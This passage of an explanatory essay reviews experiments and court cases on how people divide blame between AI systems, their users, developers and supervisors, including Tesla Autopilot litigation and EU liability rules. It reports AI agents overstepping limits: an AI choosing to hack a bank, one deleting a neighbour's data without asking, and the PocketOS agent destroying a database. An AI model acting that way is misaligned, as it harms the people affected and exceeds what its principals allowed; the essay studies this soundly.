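The third study reversed the roles. An AI tells Brown to make money, and Brown hacks the bank, either because the AI ordered the hack or because he thought of it himself. Comparing these ratings from 160 people with those from the second study shows how much blame a human and an AI received in the same role.

| Role | Blame for a human | Blame for an AI |
|---|---|---|
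| Orders the hack | 87 | 57 |
| Carries out the order | 87 | 47 |
| Asks only for money | 50 | 26 |
| Chooses to hack | 94 | 74 |

The human received 20 to 40 points more blame in every role. This fits the pattern that people judge deliberate wrongs more harshly when a human commits them. Each row compares two separately recruited samples, with average ages of 38 and 45, so differences between the participants could explain part of the gap but are unlikely to explain all of it.

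The largest gap concerns obedience. An AI that carried out an explicit order received 26 points less blame than one that chose the crime, while a human who did the same received only 7 points less. The researchers suggest that participants saw the AI as bound by its instructions and the human as free to refuse. If so, this leniency toward the AI may not last. Companies now train their assistants to turn down requests like Brown's, and people who know this could blame an obedient AI more because it could have refused.

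### Adding the developer

The fourth study, again with 160 people, added the AI's developer to the story and made that company partly at fault. In the version where Brown orders the hack, the developer had found in testing that the AI could suggest attacks on banks, and released it anyway to beat competitors. In the version where the AI chooses to hack, the developer had skipped safety tests that experts said could have predicted the failure, and Brown had gone grocery shopping and left the AI unsupervised.

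| Version of the story | User | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| User orders the hack, no developer mentioned | 87 | 47 | – |
| User orders the hack, developer ignored its tests | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| AI chooses to hack, no developer mentioned | 50 | 74 | – |
| AI chooses to hack, developer skipped tests | 36 | 68 | 82 |

When the AI chose the method and robbed the bank, participants blamed the developer more than the AI. Some philosophers worry about a "responsibility gap", in which nobody answers for the acts of a sufficiently autonomous machine, but these participants readily blamed someone. The developer had plainly broken the rules in every version of both stories, though, so the experiment can't show how much people would blame a company that had done everything right.

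Participants also blamed a developer who knew of the danger and released the system anyway about as much as one who never checked for it. The two stories differ in other ways, including whether the user was a criminal, but these results don't suggest that a company can protect itself from blame by not testing.

The user's blame fell from 50 to 36 when a developer was added to the story, even though the new version also included an accusation that the user had left the AI alone. The researchers conclude that adding another human party reduces blame on the human user but not on the AI. The evidence for this is thin, because the drop only just reached significance (*p* = 0.044) and a test of whether the developer's presence affected the user and the AI differently found no reliable difference. The AI's rating also fell, by 5 points.

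The fifth study also casts doubt on the explanation. Its story had no developer and described the AI as a language model, which planned the job, and a software tool, which carried it out. When the AI chose the method, the user's blame fell to 28 points, a larger drop than adding the developer had caused, although the story included no new human. The tool received 79 points and the model 70. Perhaps each additional party makes the user seem less important, whether or not that party is human. Participants in the last two studies were also about eight years older on average than those in the second, and older people might be more lenient towards the user.

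The result matters for cases like PocketOS, where one company's coding tool ran on another company's model. News reports that explain this arrangement could lead readers to blame the customer less than reports that just refer to "an AI" would.

Converting these ratings into shares would again be misleading. In the version where the AI chose to hack, its share of the total would drop from 60% to 37% once the developer appeared, although its rating fell by only 5 points. A company could wrongly conclude from the shares that developers draw blame away from their products.

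### When nobody knows who made the mistake

In the bank story, the reader knows who did what. Within organisations this is often unclear, and the loan experiments by Nyilasy and colleagues test how people divide responsibility in such cases. In each experiment, an audit traces a mistake to a two-member team but not to either member, and participants use a slider to divide the responsibility between the two. In some versions participants read about an employee, and in others they imagine being the employee. The figures are the employee's average share of the responsibility, out of 100.

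| Mistake | People | Employee judged | Beside a human | Beside an AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory lending | 302 | Self | 41 | 48 | 7 |
| Falsified financial information | 602 (with the next row) | Another person | 51 | 65 | 13 |
| Wrong file numbers | | Another person | 54 | 65 | 11 |
| Loans that customers couldn't afford | 296 | Self | 48 | 59 | 10 |
| Discriminatory lending | 601 (with the next row) | Another person | 55 | 64 | 9 |
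| Discriminatory lending | | Self | 45 | 56 | 10 |

In every comparison, people held the employee 7 to 13 points more responsible when the employee worked with an AI. The increase was about the same for a serious mistake, falsifying customers' finances, as for a less serious one, mixing up file numbers.

Nyilasy and colleagues find it remarkable that people assigned blame this way even when judging themselves, because people usually try to avoid responsibility for failures. Their results don't seem to support the idea that employees accept blame because working with AI threatens their sense of worth. Participants with an AI teammate felt no more threatened than the others, and those who did feel threatened accepted less responsibility. The better explanation is still that people see the AI as less autonomous, which leaves the human as the one who could have questioned or overruled it.

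In the first experiment, though, participants with an AI teammate still gave themselves slightly less than half of the responsibility. They had only shifted less of the blame than people usually do with a colleague. Answers also varied much more when the teammate was an AI. In the case of the falsified finances, the standard deviation was about 23 points with an AI teammate and 11 with a human one. Most people split responsibility roughly evenly between two human colleagues, but they disagreed about how much an AI colleague deserved.

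The slider also shifted any blame taken off the AI to the employee, so the results can't show whether people blame a human more for working with an AI or just blame the AI less. Participants had no way to blame the bank that set up the team or the company that sold it the AI.

These results differ from the bank-hacking ones, since one group of participants held the AI mainly responsible and the other the human. The stories they read can explain the difference. Observers blame the AI when it has plainly chosen the harmful act. When they have to guess who caused a mistake, they look for someone who was free to make or prevent it, and so they blame the human. Uncertainty about the cause also helped explain why a more human-like car seemed less at fault for a crash that another driver caused.

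### Two drivers in one car

Driving studies separate the two effects that the slider combines. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) described cars with a main driver and a backup driver whose job was to correct the main driver's mistakes. Either driver could be a human or a machine. Tesla's Autopilot is roughly a machine with a human backup, and Toyota's "Guardian Angel" system is the reverse.

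In the first study, 786 people in the US read about two fatal accidents. In one, the main driver heads towards a pedestrian and the backup does nothing, so both have failed. Participants rated each driver separately, out of 100, for blame and causal responsibility. Awad and colleagues found no significant difference between the two measures, so the averages combine them.

| Main driver | Backup driver | Rating for main driver | Rating for backup |
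|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 74 | 74 |
| Human | Machine | 78 | 53 |
| Machine | Human | 57 | 73 |
| Machine | Machine | 68 | 69 |

Human drivers received between 73 and 78 points of blame whether their partner was a human or a machine. The machine received 11 to 15 points less when its partner was a human than when it was another machine. The human's share of the blame rose from 50% with a human partner to between 56% and 59% with a machine, mainly because the machine was blamed less. This increase is close to the shift that Nyilasy and colleagues found with their slider, so their result could also come largely from leniency towards the AI.

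Participants rated the human and the machine as equally competent before they read about the accident, so a low opinion of the machine's driving can't explain the leniency toward it. The leniency also disappeared when only one driver made a mistake. When the backup wrongly swerved into a pedestrian, a machine backup received 84 points of blame and a human backup received 87.

A second study, with 779 people, included cars with a single driver. The human in an ordinary car and the machine in a fully autonomous one both received 76 points for failing to avoid the pedestrian, so the extra blame for machines seen in later driving experiments did not appear. Participants rated either the car or its manufacturer, and Awad and colleagues combined the two ratings, which may have hidden a difference. In a third study, where the driver had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five,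 it made no difference whether the driver was a human or a machine.

People also gave some blame to passengers who could not have done anything, assigning occupants of the fully autonomous car 30 to 33 points. Awad and colleagues suggest that passengers may seem to accept some responsibility by getting in. Makers of ordinary cars received 18 to 36 points for accidents that a human driver caused, so some of the passengers' blame may be the small amount that people give to anyone a researcher asks about.

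The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars* reports that the complete project questioned almost 5,000 people. Iyad Rahwan, one of the researchers, warned that the public, and perhaps the courts, would tend to absolve the technology and therefore its manufacturers. The announcement suggests that people do not yet see an AI-controlled car as an agent that can decide freely. Nyilasy and colleagues make a similar argument about AI in offices.

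### A driver who could not have taken over

*Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people take into account that a backup driver may have the controls but no realistic chance to use them. The researchers told 250 people about a car that drives itself for a long time, meets a situation it can't handle, and asks the driver to take over immediately. The driver fails and the car crashes. Depending on the version, the driver had been paying full attention, had looked away for a few seconds or a few minutes to use the car's entertainment system, or had drifted into thoughts about dinner or holidays.

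Participants rated a distracted driver's awareness of the road about 31 points out of 100 lower than an attentive driver's, and thought the distracted driver was less able to take control. Yet they held the distracted driver about 10 points more responsible. Their view of the driver's ability to intervene had no measurable effect on how responsible they held the driver. None of the blame moved to the car or its manufacturer, with the car receiving about 65 points less than the driver and the manufacturer about 56 points less.

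This seems to contradict the path model, which predicts less blame for a driver who couldn't intervene. But participants may have blamed drivers for failing earlier in their obligation to pay attention. Drunk drivers can't brake in time either, but people don't usually excuse them, because they had an obligation to stay sober. This explanation works less well for drivers whose minds wandered. They didn't decide to stop concentrating, yet participants blamed them about as much as those who went looking for a podcast.

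Beckers and colleagues think these judgments are unreasonable. Years of research show that people supervising a machine can't stay alert for long and need time to understand a situation before they can act. A fair observer would put some of the blame on whoever designed a job that humans are bad at. Few participants did, perhaps because the public doesn't know this research. Those who mentioned the manufacturer's shortcomings in their explanations gave the driver less of the responsibility.

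The mere existence of an override seems to strongly affect whom people hold responsible. Beckers and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which people shifted responsibility to the vehicle or its manufacturer when the car had no steering wheel, pedals or switch for a human to intervene. A company that adds a manual mode therefore leaves its customer open to blame, even if the customer could not have used it in time. Beckers and colleagues deliberately asked about responsibility in a broad sense, covering legal and causal responsibility as well as moral blame, so the effect on blame alone could be smaller.

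### What happens to the AI's share in court

Nguyen and colleagues studied how people divide blame in a courtroom, where none can be assigned to the AI itself. They asked 199 people in the US to act as jurors in two of four invented cases. In one, a restaurant owner gives an AI the password to a server that a neighbour's business also uses, and asks it to fix a slow website. The AI finds the server full and, without asking, deletes old data, most of which belongs to the neighbour. The neighbour had ignored two emails recommending backups. The other cases concern a weight-loss plan, a cloned voice that a scammer uses to fake a kidnapping, and an AI that leaks an author's unpublished novel.

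In the first round, about a third of the jurors gave the AI some of the fault. They did so most often when the AI itself had done something wrong, in 40% of answers about the leaked novel and 37% of answers about the deleted data. For the weight-loss plan, where the AI had told people with kidney conditions to see a doctor, 10% of answers gave it some of the fault.

Nguyen and colleagues then told the jurors that an AI system is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again without the AI. Three jurors had given identical answers about the novel the first time.

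| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three jurors | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| If the company takes the AI's whole share | 10 | 55 | 35 | – |
| If everyone's share grows in proportion | 12 | 47 | 41 | – |
| Second answer, juror A | 10 | 55 | 35 | – |
| Second answer, juror B | 12 | 47 | 41 | – |
| Second answer, juror C | 25 | 30 | 45 | – |

Juror A moved the AI's 15% to the company. Juror B spread it over the author, the user and the company in proportion to their existing shares, saying that "the people and company involved should share that responsibility". Juror C added 15 points to the author's share and 10 to the user's, and reduced the company's. If the author had lost $100,000, juror C's change would reduce the author's compensation by $15,000 under the common rule that deducts a victim's own share of the fault.

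Nguyen and colleagues call this "blame leakage" and measure it in two ways. Under the absolute measure, the company should take on all the blame for what the AI did wrong, so any of the AI's share that reaches the victim or the user counts as a leak. By this measure, jurors B and C leaked blame, as did 73% of the answers that had blamed the AI. The proportional measure counts only the blame that the victim or user gained beyond what they would have if everyone's share had grown in the same proportion. By this measure, only juror C and 27% of answers leaked blame.

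The choice between the absolute and proportional measures depends on what one thinks a company owes for its product. The law normally makes employers answer for their employees' mistakes, and a company that replaces staff with AI agents arguably shouldn't get better terms. The EU's new rules, which apply to AI products released from December 9, 2026, hold companies liable for defective products without proof of carelessness. The absolute measure is the right one under either approach. One juror who took this position wrote, "If a machine cannot be held accountable, then its creator should bear the burden." The proportional measure follows what American courts usually do when one of several defendants can't pay, and it is the fairer test of whether jurors treated victims and users unusually harshly.

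Indecision may account for some of the smaller figure, since people who divide 100 points twice seldom choose the same proportions. Nguyen and colleagues reminded jurors of their first answers, which should have reduced this. They also allowed for small changes, but only up to one point or a tenth of the AI's share, whichever was larger. The jurors all had university degrees, worked alone and read a paragraph about each case, whereas a real jury would hear days of evidence and argue about it.

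The jurors' yes/no answers about cause, intention, obligation and capacity gave the path model mixed support. When the model predicted that one party deserved more fault than another, that party received at least as much in 84% of comparisons, against 58% if shares were assigned at random. The model did much worse at predicting when two parties would receive similar amounts (37%, against 27% at random). People seem to use obligation and capacity to judge who deserves more blame, but not how much more.

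Nguyen and colleagues suggest joint and several liability, a legal remedy under which a victim can collect the full award from any defendant who was at fault. If jurors shift the AI's share to a user who has no money, the victim can then recover it from the company. The rule would not help victims who receive the extra blame themselves, and in 23 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, the blame shifted from the AI went only to the victim. In the experiment, jurors who learned about rules of this kind rarely changed their verdicts enough to affect who had to pay (3.9% of answers, compared with 2.3% among those who had learned only about ordinary proportional rules). This finding is relevant to a possible objection to such rules, that sympathetic jurors would invent some fault for a rich company so that the victim gets paid.

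Who should pay is also a separate question from who is to blame. Nguyen and colleagues cite research by Lima and colleagues in which people held both users and developers responsible for harm caused by machines, but expected developers to pay more.

### Supervisors in name only

A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled, which shields the system and its makers. Nguyen and colleagues see the leaks they describe as a related problem, and the driving and office experiments suggest how this happens. People assume that the nearest human was free to step in, they blame the machine less because a human was beside it, and they don't reduce the human's blame much when stepping in was unrealistic.

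After the first fatal crash of a Tesla on Autopilot, in May 2016, Tesla said that neither the driver nor the software had noticed a white trailer against a bright sky. Awad and colleagues describe how press coverage then focused on the driver, who had died, and on a rumour that he had been watching a Harry Potter film. Further investigation found no evidence for the rumour.

Capable AI agents could make this worse. Suppose an employee must approve each of an agent's 300 actions a day, and 299 of them are fine. The employee will learn to click "approve" every time, because there is almost never a reason not to. When the one bad action deletes a database, observers will see that the employee could have stopped it and that the agent had approval. As agents improve, their mistakes become rarer and it becomes harder to stay alert for them. None of the experiments tested this situation directly,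 but the drivers in the study by Beckers and colleagues were in much the same position.

A company that deploys such an agent should therefore be careful about whom it names as a supervisor. The role is fair if the person can understand what the agent is about to do, has enough time to consider it, and has the authority to refuse without being punished for the delay. This is only practical if the agent rarely asks for approval, for instance before it deletes data or moves money. It can do routine work without approval, within limits the company sets and answers for. If nobody can meet those conditions, it is more honest for the company to accept that the agent acts on its behalf than to hold an employee responsible for decisions the employee can't really make.

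Nyilasy and colleagues similarly recommend that organisations spell out who may overrule the AI, when a decision must go to somebody more senior, and whether the AI's recommendations are binding or only advice. They also want companies to teach staff how to judge responsibility when an AI is involved, as well as how to use it. Many employers tell staff to "own the outcome" of work they do with AI. If people already accept more than their share of the blame, that message may mainly add to the burden on employees who did nothing wrong, and the company will learn less about what the software did.

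A company's records can decide which of these stories people believe. In the bank-hacking study, participants rated the user's blame at 87 when the user had chosen the method and 50 when the AI had, so the exact instruction matters as much as the damage. A useful log would include the user's words, the agent's permissions and who granted them, the options the agent considered, and which part of the system issued the harmful command. When an agent combines one company's tool with another company's model, knowing which part issued the command may settle a dispute between the two. The file should also include the developer's test results, because participants blamed developers heavily both for ignoring tests and for not running them. An agent's later explanation, like the PocketOS "confession", can't replace a log made at the time.

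A log can also mislead if it shows only that a supervisor clicked "approve" at 14:02, because the supervisor then appears to have chosen the harm. The log should show what was on the screen, how many other requests were waiting, and how many seconds the supervisor had to read them.

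## How statements about competence change blame

A competence disclosure is a statement that tells people what an AI can and can't do, such as a sales page, product name, warning or published error rate. Like a log of what was on a supervisor's screen, a disclosure can show what someone knew about the AI's limits. Its effect on blame depends partly on when people receive it. A user who reads it before a failure can act on it, and observers may later ask why the user didn't, while a juror who hears it afterward can only use it to judge what other people did.

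### Explaining a single decision

Some AI systems give reasons for their decisions, an approach known as explainable AI. Its supporters hope these reasons will help to hold the right people responsible when a decision causes harm, but the experiments so far offer little support for this.

In *Moral reasoning in a digital age* (2024), Mara, Leichtmann and colleagues had 410 people sort photographs of mushrooms into those they would pick and those they would leave. An app called Forestly showed them an AI's verdict on each one. About half of the participants also saw visual explanations, which highlighted the parts of the picture that had most influenced the verdict and showed similar pictures from the AI's training data. Participants then imagined that they had picked a mushroom on the AI's advice and given it to a friend, who was poisoned. They rated from 1 to 7 how much blame the AI and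 they themselves deserved. In a second experiment, 501 people did a similar task as a game and saw either one type of explanation or none.

| Experiment and explanation | Blame for the AI | Blame for oneself |
|---|---|---|
| 1. None | 4.15 | 5.34 |
| 1. Highlighted regions and similar pictures | 3.72 | 5.53 |
| 2. None | 4.72 | 4.61 |
| 2. Highlighted regions | 4.53 | 4.71 |
| 2. Similar pictures | 4.62 | 4.95 |
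| 2. Highlighted regions with labels | 4.60 | 4.74 |

In the first experiment, explanations slightly lowered blame for the AI (*d* = 0.25), and the slight rise in self-blame could be due to chance. In the second, none of the three explanations significantly changed blame for the AI or oneself. The second experiment doesn't confirm the effect, but it doesn't rule it out either, because each group had only about 125 people and a drop as large as the first experiment's is within the margin of error for all three explanations.

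Mara and colleagues suspected that people use an AI as a scapegoat and that explanations make this harder, because a user who can see that the app focused on the wrong part of a mushroom has less excuse for trusting it. If so, people who blamed the AI more should have blamed themselves less, but in the second experiment the two ratings were unrelated (correlation 0.01). People who blamed the AI more also tended to blame its developers more (0.63). Those who thought they could have spotted the mistake blamed themselves slightly more (0.17), as the path model predicts.

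*Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) reports three experiments that tested written explanations with 1,153 people. In the first, a company's AI rejects a job applicant called Taylor. It gives no reason, says that Taylor lacks experience, or says that it rejected Taylor because she is a woman. In the other two, a hospital's AI gives Taylor low priority despite worrying symptoms, such as those of a heart attack. Taylor then either gets medication after a long wait or dies.

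Participants noticed when the AI explained itself, but an ordinary reason did not change how much they blamed the AI, its developer or the organisation using it. A discriminatory reason raised blame for the developer, with a partial eta squared of 0.17 in the hiring experiment and 0.06 to 0.07 in the hospital ones. It raised blame for the organisation less, and blame for the AI hardly at all. Participants seem to have treated the sexist explanation as evidence about the people who built and used the system.

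In the third experiment, Lima and colleagues also told some participants that the AI had learned which patients to prioritise without explicit rules from its developer. This barely changed how much control participants thought the developer had over the decision, and it did not detectably change blame. Blame for the AI depended more on whether participants thought a machine could be blamed at all. Those who wrote comments such as "blame cannot be assigned to software" gave the AI very little blame. A statistical model explained about 3% of the variation in blame for the AI without the content of these comments and 44% with it. Part of that link is to be expected, because participants wrote the comments to justify the ratings they had just given.

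The Linz participants used the app 10 or 15 times and saw how it reached its verdicts, so they could learn something about how skilled it was. A sentence about Taylor's lack of experience doesn't show whether the AI is good at choosing programmers. This may be why only the mushroom explanations had any effect on blame for the AI, although the two sets of experiments also differ in the kind of harm and in who suffered it. Lima and colleagues also mention an early experiment by Kim and Hinds in which people blamed a machine's users less if the machine explained its mistake. Giving an explanation doesn't reliably change blame by itself, and what the explanation says probably matters more than whether there is one.

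### Error rates in a malpractice case

Error rates describe an AI's general performance, so they should affect blame more directly. In *Fault Lines*, Garris (2025) describes a *NEJM AI* study by Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues. More than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a chest abnormality on a scan. In the chest case, the delay in treatment led to the patient's death. These are the results for the brain bleed case.

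| What the jurors read | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist worked without AI | 56% |
| The AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| The AI missed the bleed too, and jurors learned its error rate | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed, but the radiologist did not | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist fared worse when the AI had found the bleed than when there was no AI, which Bernstein calls an "AI penalty". The gap converts to a *d* of about 0.4. The AI's warning gave the radiologist a chance to foresee the harm, so under the path model it should make the miss harder to excuse. When the AI had also missed the bleed, learning its error rate made jurors more favorable to the radiologist by a similar amount (*d* of about 0.4). Bernstein says that jurors who knew the AI was imperfect also had more sympathy for radiologists who contradicted it.

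Bernstein thinks people tend to believe that AI "is magic and gets everything perfect", and that an error rate corrects this inflated view of its competence. But when the AI and the radiologist agreed, the error rate may have helped the radiologist for a different reason. The jurors learned the false omission rate, the share of the AI's all-clears that are wrong. This is usually small, so it could have persuaded jurors that the AI was very reliable and that the radiologist had good grounds for agreeing with it. Under this explanation the number raised jurors' opinion of the AI, whereas under Bernstein's it lowered it. To decide between them, researchers would need to ask jurors how competent they thought the AI was. The jurors were judging the radiologist's legal liability, so the results don't show how much they blamed the AI or its maker.

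The choice of error rate can matter as much as the decision to publish one. Suppose an AI reads 1,000 scans, 50 of which show a bleed. It flags 45 of those, misses 5, and raises 50 false alarms. The three rates below all describe this system.

| What the rate measures | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Bleeds that the AI misses | 5 of 50 | 10% |
| All-clears that are wrong (false omission rate) | 5 of 905 | 0.6% |
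| Alarms that are wrong (false discovery rate) | 50 of 95 | 53% |

A lawyer defending a radiologist who accepted a wrong all-clear would prefer to quote 0.6%, and the patient's lawyer would prefer 10%. A lawyer defending a radiologist who dismissed a correct alarm would quote 53%. The fairest figure is how often the kind of result the radiologist saw, an all-clear or an alarm, is wrong. Even that figure isn't enough to decide who is to blame. This system's alarms are real almost half the time, so a radiologist who ignores one without a second look is still careless.

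A follow-up study varied how the radiologist used the AI. According to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, nearly 300 mock jurors judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. 75% found the radiologist at fault for missing it after reading the scan once, compared with 53% after reading it twice. The difference is a *d* of roughly 0.5, about as large as the effects of the AI's warning and the error rate in the earlier study. The radiologist was wrong in both versions, so jurors apparently gave credit for the effort to check. These percentages may change, since Bernstein told Penn State that people's views of AI, and how those views affect human liability, are changing quickly.

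### Descriptions that set expectations

People often read a description of an AI before they use it. In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020) tested the effect of such descriptions. They told four groups of people that a travel-booking chatbot was "modeled after" a toddler, an inexperienced teenager, a trained professional travel assistant or a shrewd travel executive. A fifth group read no description. The "chatbot" was a customer-support worker who typed replies without knowing which description the participant had seen, so the worker's performance did not depend on the description.

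Before the chat, the 140 participants in the main experiment expected the chatbots described as a toddler or a teenager to be less usable than the two described as professionals (2.41 against 3.10 on a five-point scale). People who had read no description expected almost as much as those who had read about a professional (2.99), so participants started with a high opinion of the chatbot. After the chat, the order reversed, and the chatbots with humble descriptions scored 4.02 for usability against 3.58 for the others. People were also more willing to go on using those with humble descriptions (4.25 against 3.42, a *d* of about 0.7).

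Khadpe and colleagues explain this with contrast theory, which holds that people judge an experience by how far it departs from what they expected. The rival assimilation theory, which predicts that people see what they expect to see, fitted the results for warmth better than those for competence. The experiment did not measure blame, and the chatbot did nothing harmful, so the results bear on blame only indirectly. If a modest description makes the same performance look better, it may also make the same failure look less shocking. Similarly, in experiments by Crolic and colleagues, warning people not to expect too much of a bot removed the penalty for a human-like one.

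Modest claims about an AI's competence probably protect the AI from blame better than they protect whoever deployed it. An agent described as a toddler can be forgiven for booking the wrong flight, but a company that described its agent that way and then gave it a live database would look reckless. Similarly, the incapable drivers in the taxi experiment may have seemed at fault for driving at all.

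The other reason is commercial. In a separate study by Khadpe and colleagues, people said they would rather try chatbots that sounded competent. A company that wants new customers therefore has an incentive to promise a lot, even if those customers later like the product less. People will quote the same descriptions that attracted buyers when something goes wrong.

### Warnings and expressed doubt

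Many chatbots display a warning that AI can make mistakes, and some indicate how likely an answer is to be correct. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured blame after either kind of statement. Studies of expressed uncertainty have mostly examined whether people trust the AI or follow its advice.

The path model predicts that a warning will lower blame for the AI, because observers will think it less able to avoid the mistake. It also predicts more blame for the user, who could now foresee the harm and had more reason to check. In the mock-jury study by Nguyen and colleagues, a prior warning counts as one source of an obligation to prevent harm. The prediction for the company is unclear, because the warning shows some care but also proves that the company knew about the problem when it released the product.

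The closest evidence comes from experiments with other aims. In the mock-jury study, participants blamed the AI that deleted data without asking more often than the AI that had advised some dieters to see a doctor. The two cases differ in many other ways, so the advice to see a doctor may have had little effect on blame.

The mushroom app displayed a confidence level between 40% and 100% with its verdicts for all participants, so the researchers couldn't measure its effect. They suggest that people might blame a more confident app more and even feel deceived by it. This seems likely, because a confident answer raises expectations and discourages the user from checking. But the extra blame would often be unfair if the app is well designed. Even when a displayed confidence of 95% is accurate, one in 20 such verdicts will be wrong, and the poisoned friend's case will be one of them. A single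 failure can't show whether the app overstated its confidence. If 50 of its last 1,000 verdicts at that level were wrong, its confidence was accurate, but if 200 were wrong, the company has been misleading its users and deserves blame for that even when nobody falls ill.

### Advertised ability in American law

Courts and regulators have had to decide how to respond when a company describes its product as more capable than it is. The best-known example is Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls speed, but the driver has to supervise it.

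In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to get it. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, the car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked car. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% liable. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation came to about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages against the company alone.

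Electrek argues that McGee thought he could look for his phone because Tesla's marketing had led him to believe Autopilot would prevent a crash. On this view, the advertising helped cause the accident and was also a reason for moral disapproval. The jurors still held McGee at fault, but they assigned Tesla a third of the blame, far more than survey participants usually give a manufacturer when a human driver could take over. In the experiment by Beckers and colleagues, for instance, participants held the driver much more responsible than the manufacturer. The Miami jurors may have differed because they saw internal evidence from Tesla and heard how it had marketed Autopilot. One verdict can't prove this, because no other jury heard the same case without the marketing evidence.

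The verdict is not final. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused in February 2026 to overturn it, writing that the evidence "more than supports" the jury's decision. Tesla appealed. In July, Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw out the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, arguing that very large awards discourage useful innovation. If that limit applies to Tesla's own share of the compensation, it would cut the punitive damages from $200 million to about $130 million. A business coalition led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which lists the appeal as pending, objects to a rule that would require carmakers to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry.

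California's case against Tesla was about its advertising and did not involve an accident. From May 2021, Tesla's website described its driver-assistance features as "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". It also said the system was designed for trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat", although the cars could not drive themselves. In December 2025, according to *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), the California Department of Motor Vehicles adopted an administrative judge's finding that both names were misleading and broke state law. The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars for 30 days. The department did not impose the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to stop misusing the word "Autopilot".

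*California may suspend Tesla sales after judge flags "autopilot" as misleading* reports that the judge thought a reasonable consumer would expect a car with Full Self-Driving Capability to travel safely without a driver's constant attention. Electrek (2026) quotes the judge as saying that Tesla's choice of names followed a "tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers". Buyers can read the abilities they hope for into a vague name, while the company can say it never promised them.

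Tesla avoided the suspension by no longer using "Autopilot" in its California marketing (California DMV, *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026). It had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". In February 2026, Tesla asked a Los Angeles court to cancel the DMV's order, which it considers "deeply flawed" (Konnath, *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser*, 2026).

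A third route is a claim for misrepresentation, which depends on what the company told the buyer. The Chinese news report *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (IT之家, 2026) covers a lawsuit over the death of Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez, whose Tesla hit a fire engine in 2023 while on Autopilot. In May 2025, a federal judge dismissed the claim that Tesla had concealed facts but let the fraud claim go ahead, reasoning that the name "Autopilot" was misleading and that Elon Musk's public statements could support a lawsuit. Tesla settled in September 2026 on confidential terms, so no jury decided how much Musk's claims had contributed.

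### The European test

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. To decide this, a court must consider all the circumstances, including how the company presented the product, its instructions, its reasonably foreseeable uses, and the effect of any ability to keep learning after release.

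A company that advertises an AI system as able to work alone may therefore raise the standard by which a court will judge the system. The legal test resembles the psychological one, in which a failure looks worse when people expected more, but a court considers the safety the public is entitled to expect, not what a particular buyer hoped or feared. This should protect companies from claims based on unrealistic expectations, and should also protect customers when a company discloses a danger only in small print.

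The directive's preamble explains that a warning can't by itself make an otherwise defective product safe. The directive also doesn't let a company use a contract to exclude its liability to the injured person. An injured person's own carelessness can still reduce the compensation, so a user who ignored a clear and practical warning may receive less.

The directive would not have helped PocketOS, because only individuals can claim under it and it covers lost data only if nobody used the data for professional purposes. Businesses that lose records to an AI agent will mostly have to rely on their contracts and on national law, so the wording of the seller's claims matters more to them.

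### Rewriting a vague claim

No experiment has tested the following advice, which is inferred from the studies of blame and the legal cases. A company should say in which situations its AI does well and badly, because people judge a failure partly by whether that kind of agent could have handled that kind of situation. It should also give the number of tests behind a success rate and say who has to check what, and when.

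Take an invented advertisement for an AI agent like the one that deleted PocketOS's data: "Our agent maintains your databases autonomously, with 97% reliability." A reader can't tell what counts as reliable, how many jobs the figure comes from, or whether the other 3% are typing errors or disasters. "Autonomously" suggests that nobody needs to watch. A better version, again with invented figures, might read:

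> We ran the agent on 2,000 maintenance jobs, using copies of real databases, and it completed 1,940 correctly. In 6 of the 60 failures, it deleted or overwrote data. It did worst when login details didn't match, completing 31 of 40 such jobs. It can't always tell whether a storage volume also holds backups. Before it deletes anything, it stops and shows the volume's contents to a person you have named, who must confirm that a copy exists somewhere else. We are responsible for making sure it always stops there.

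The version with counts lets a reader see how precise the figures are. A 97% success rate over 2,000 jobs means that the true rate for jobs like these is very probably between 96% and 98%. The figure for mismatched credentials, the situation that caused the PocketOS disaster, is much less precise, because 31 successes in 40 jobs could come from an agent that succeeds anywhere from about 62% to 88% of the time. A company that found this out before release would have a good reason to run more tests of that situation.

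Counts matter even more for rare disasters. If an agent has never destroyed data in 300 tests, its true rate of doing so could still be as high as 1%, because the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests. A customer who gives such an agent 1,000 jobs a year might lose data 10 times. The statement "It has never deleted a customer's data" is therefore true of that agent but gives the customer very little information about the risk.

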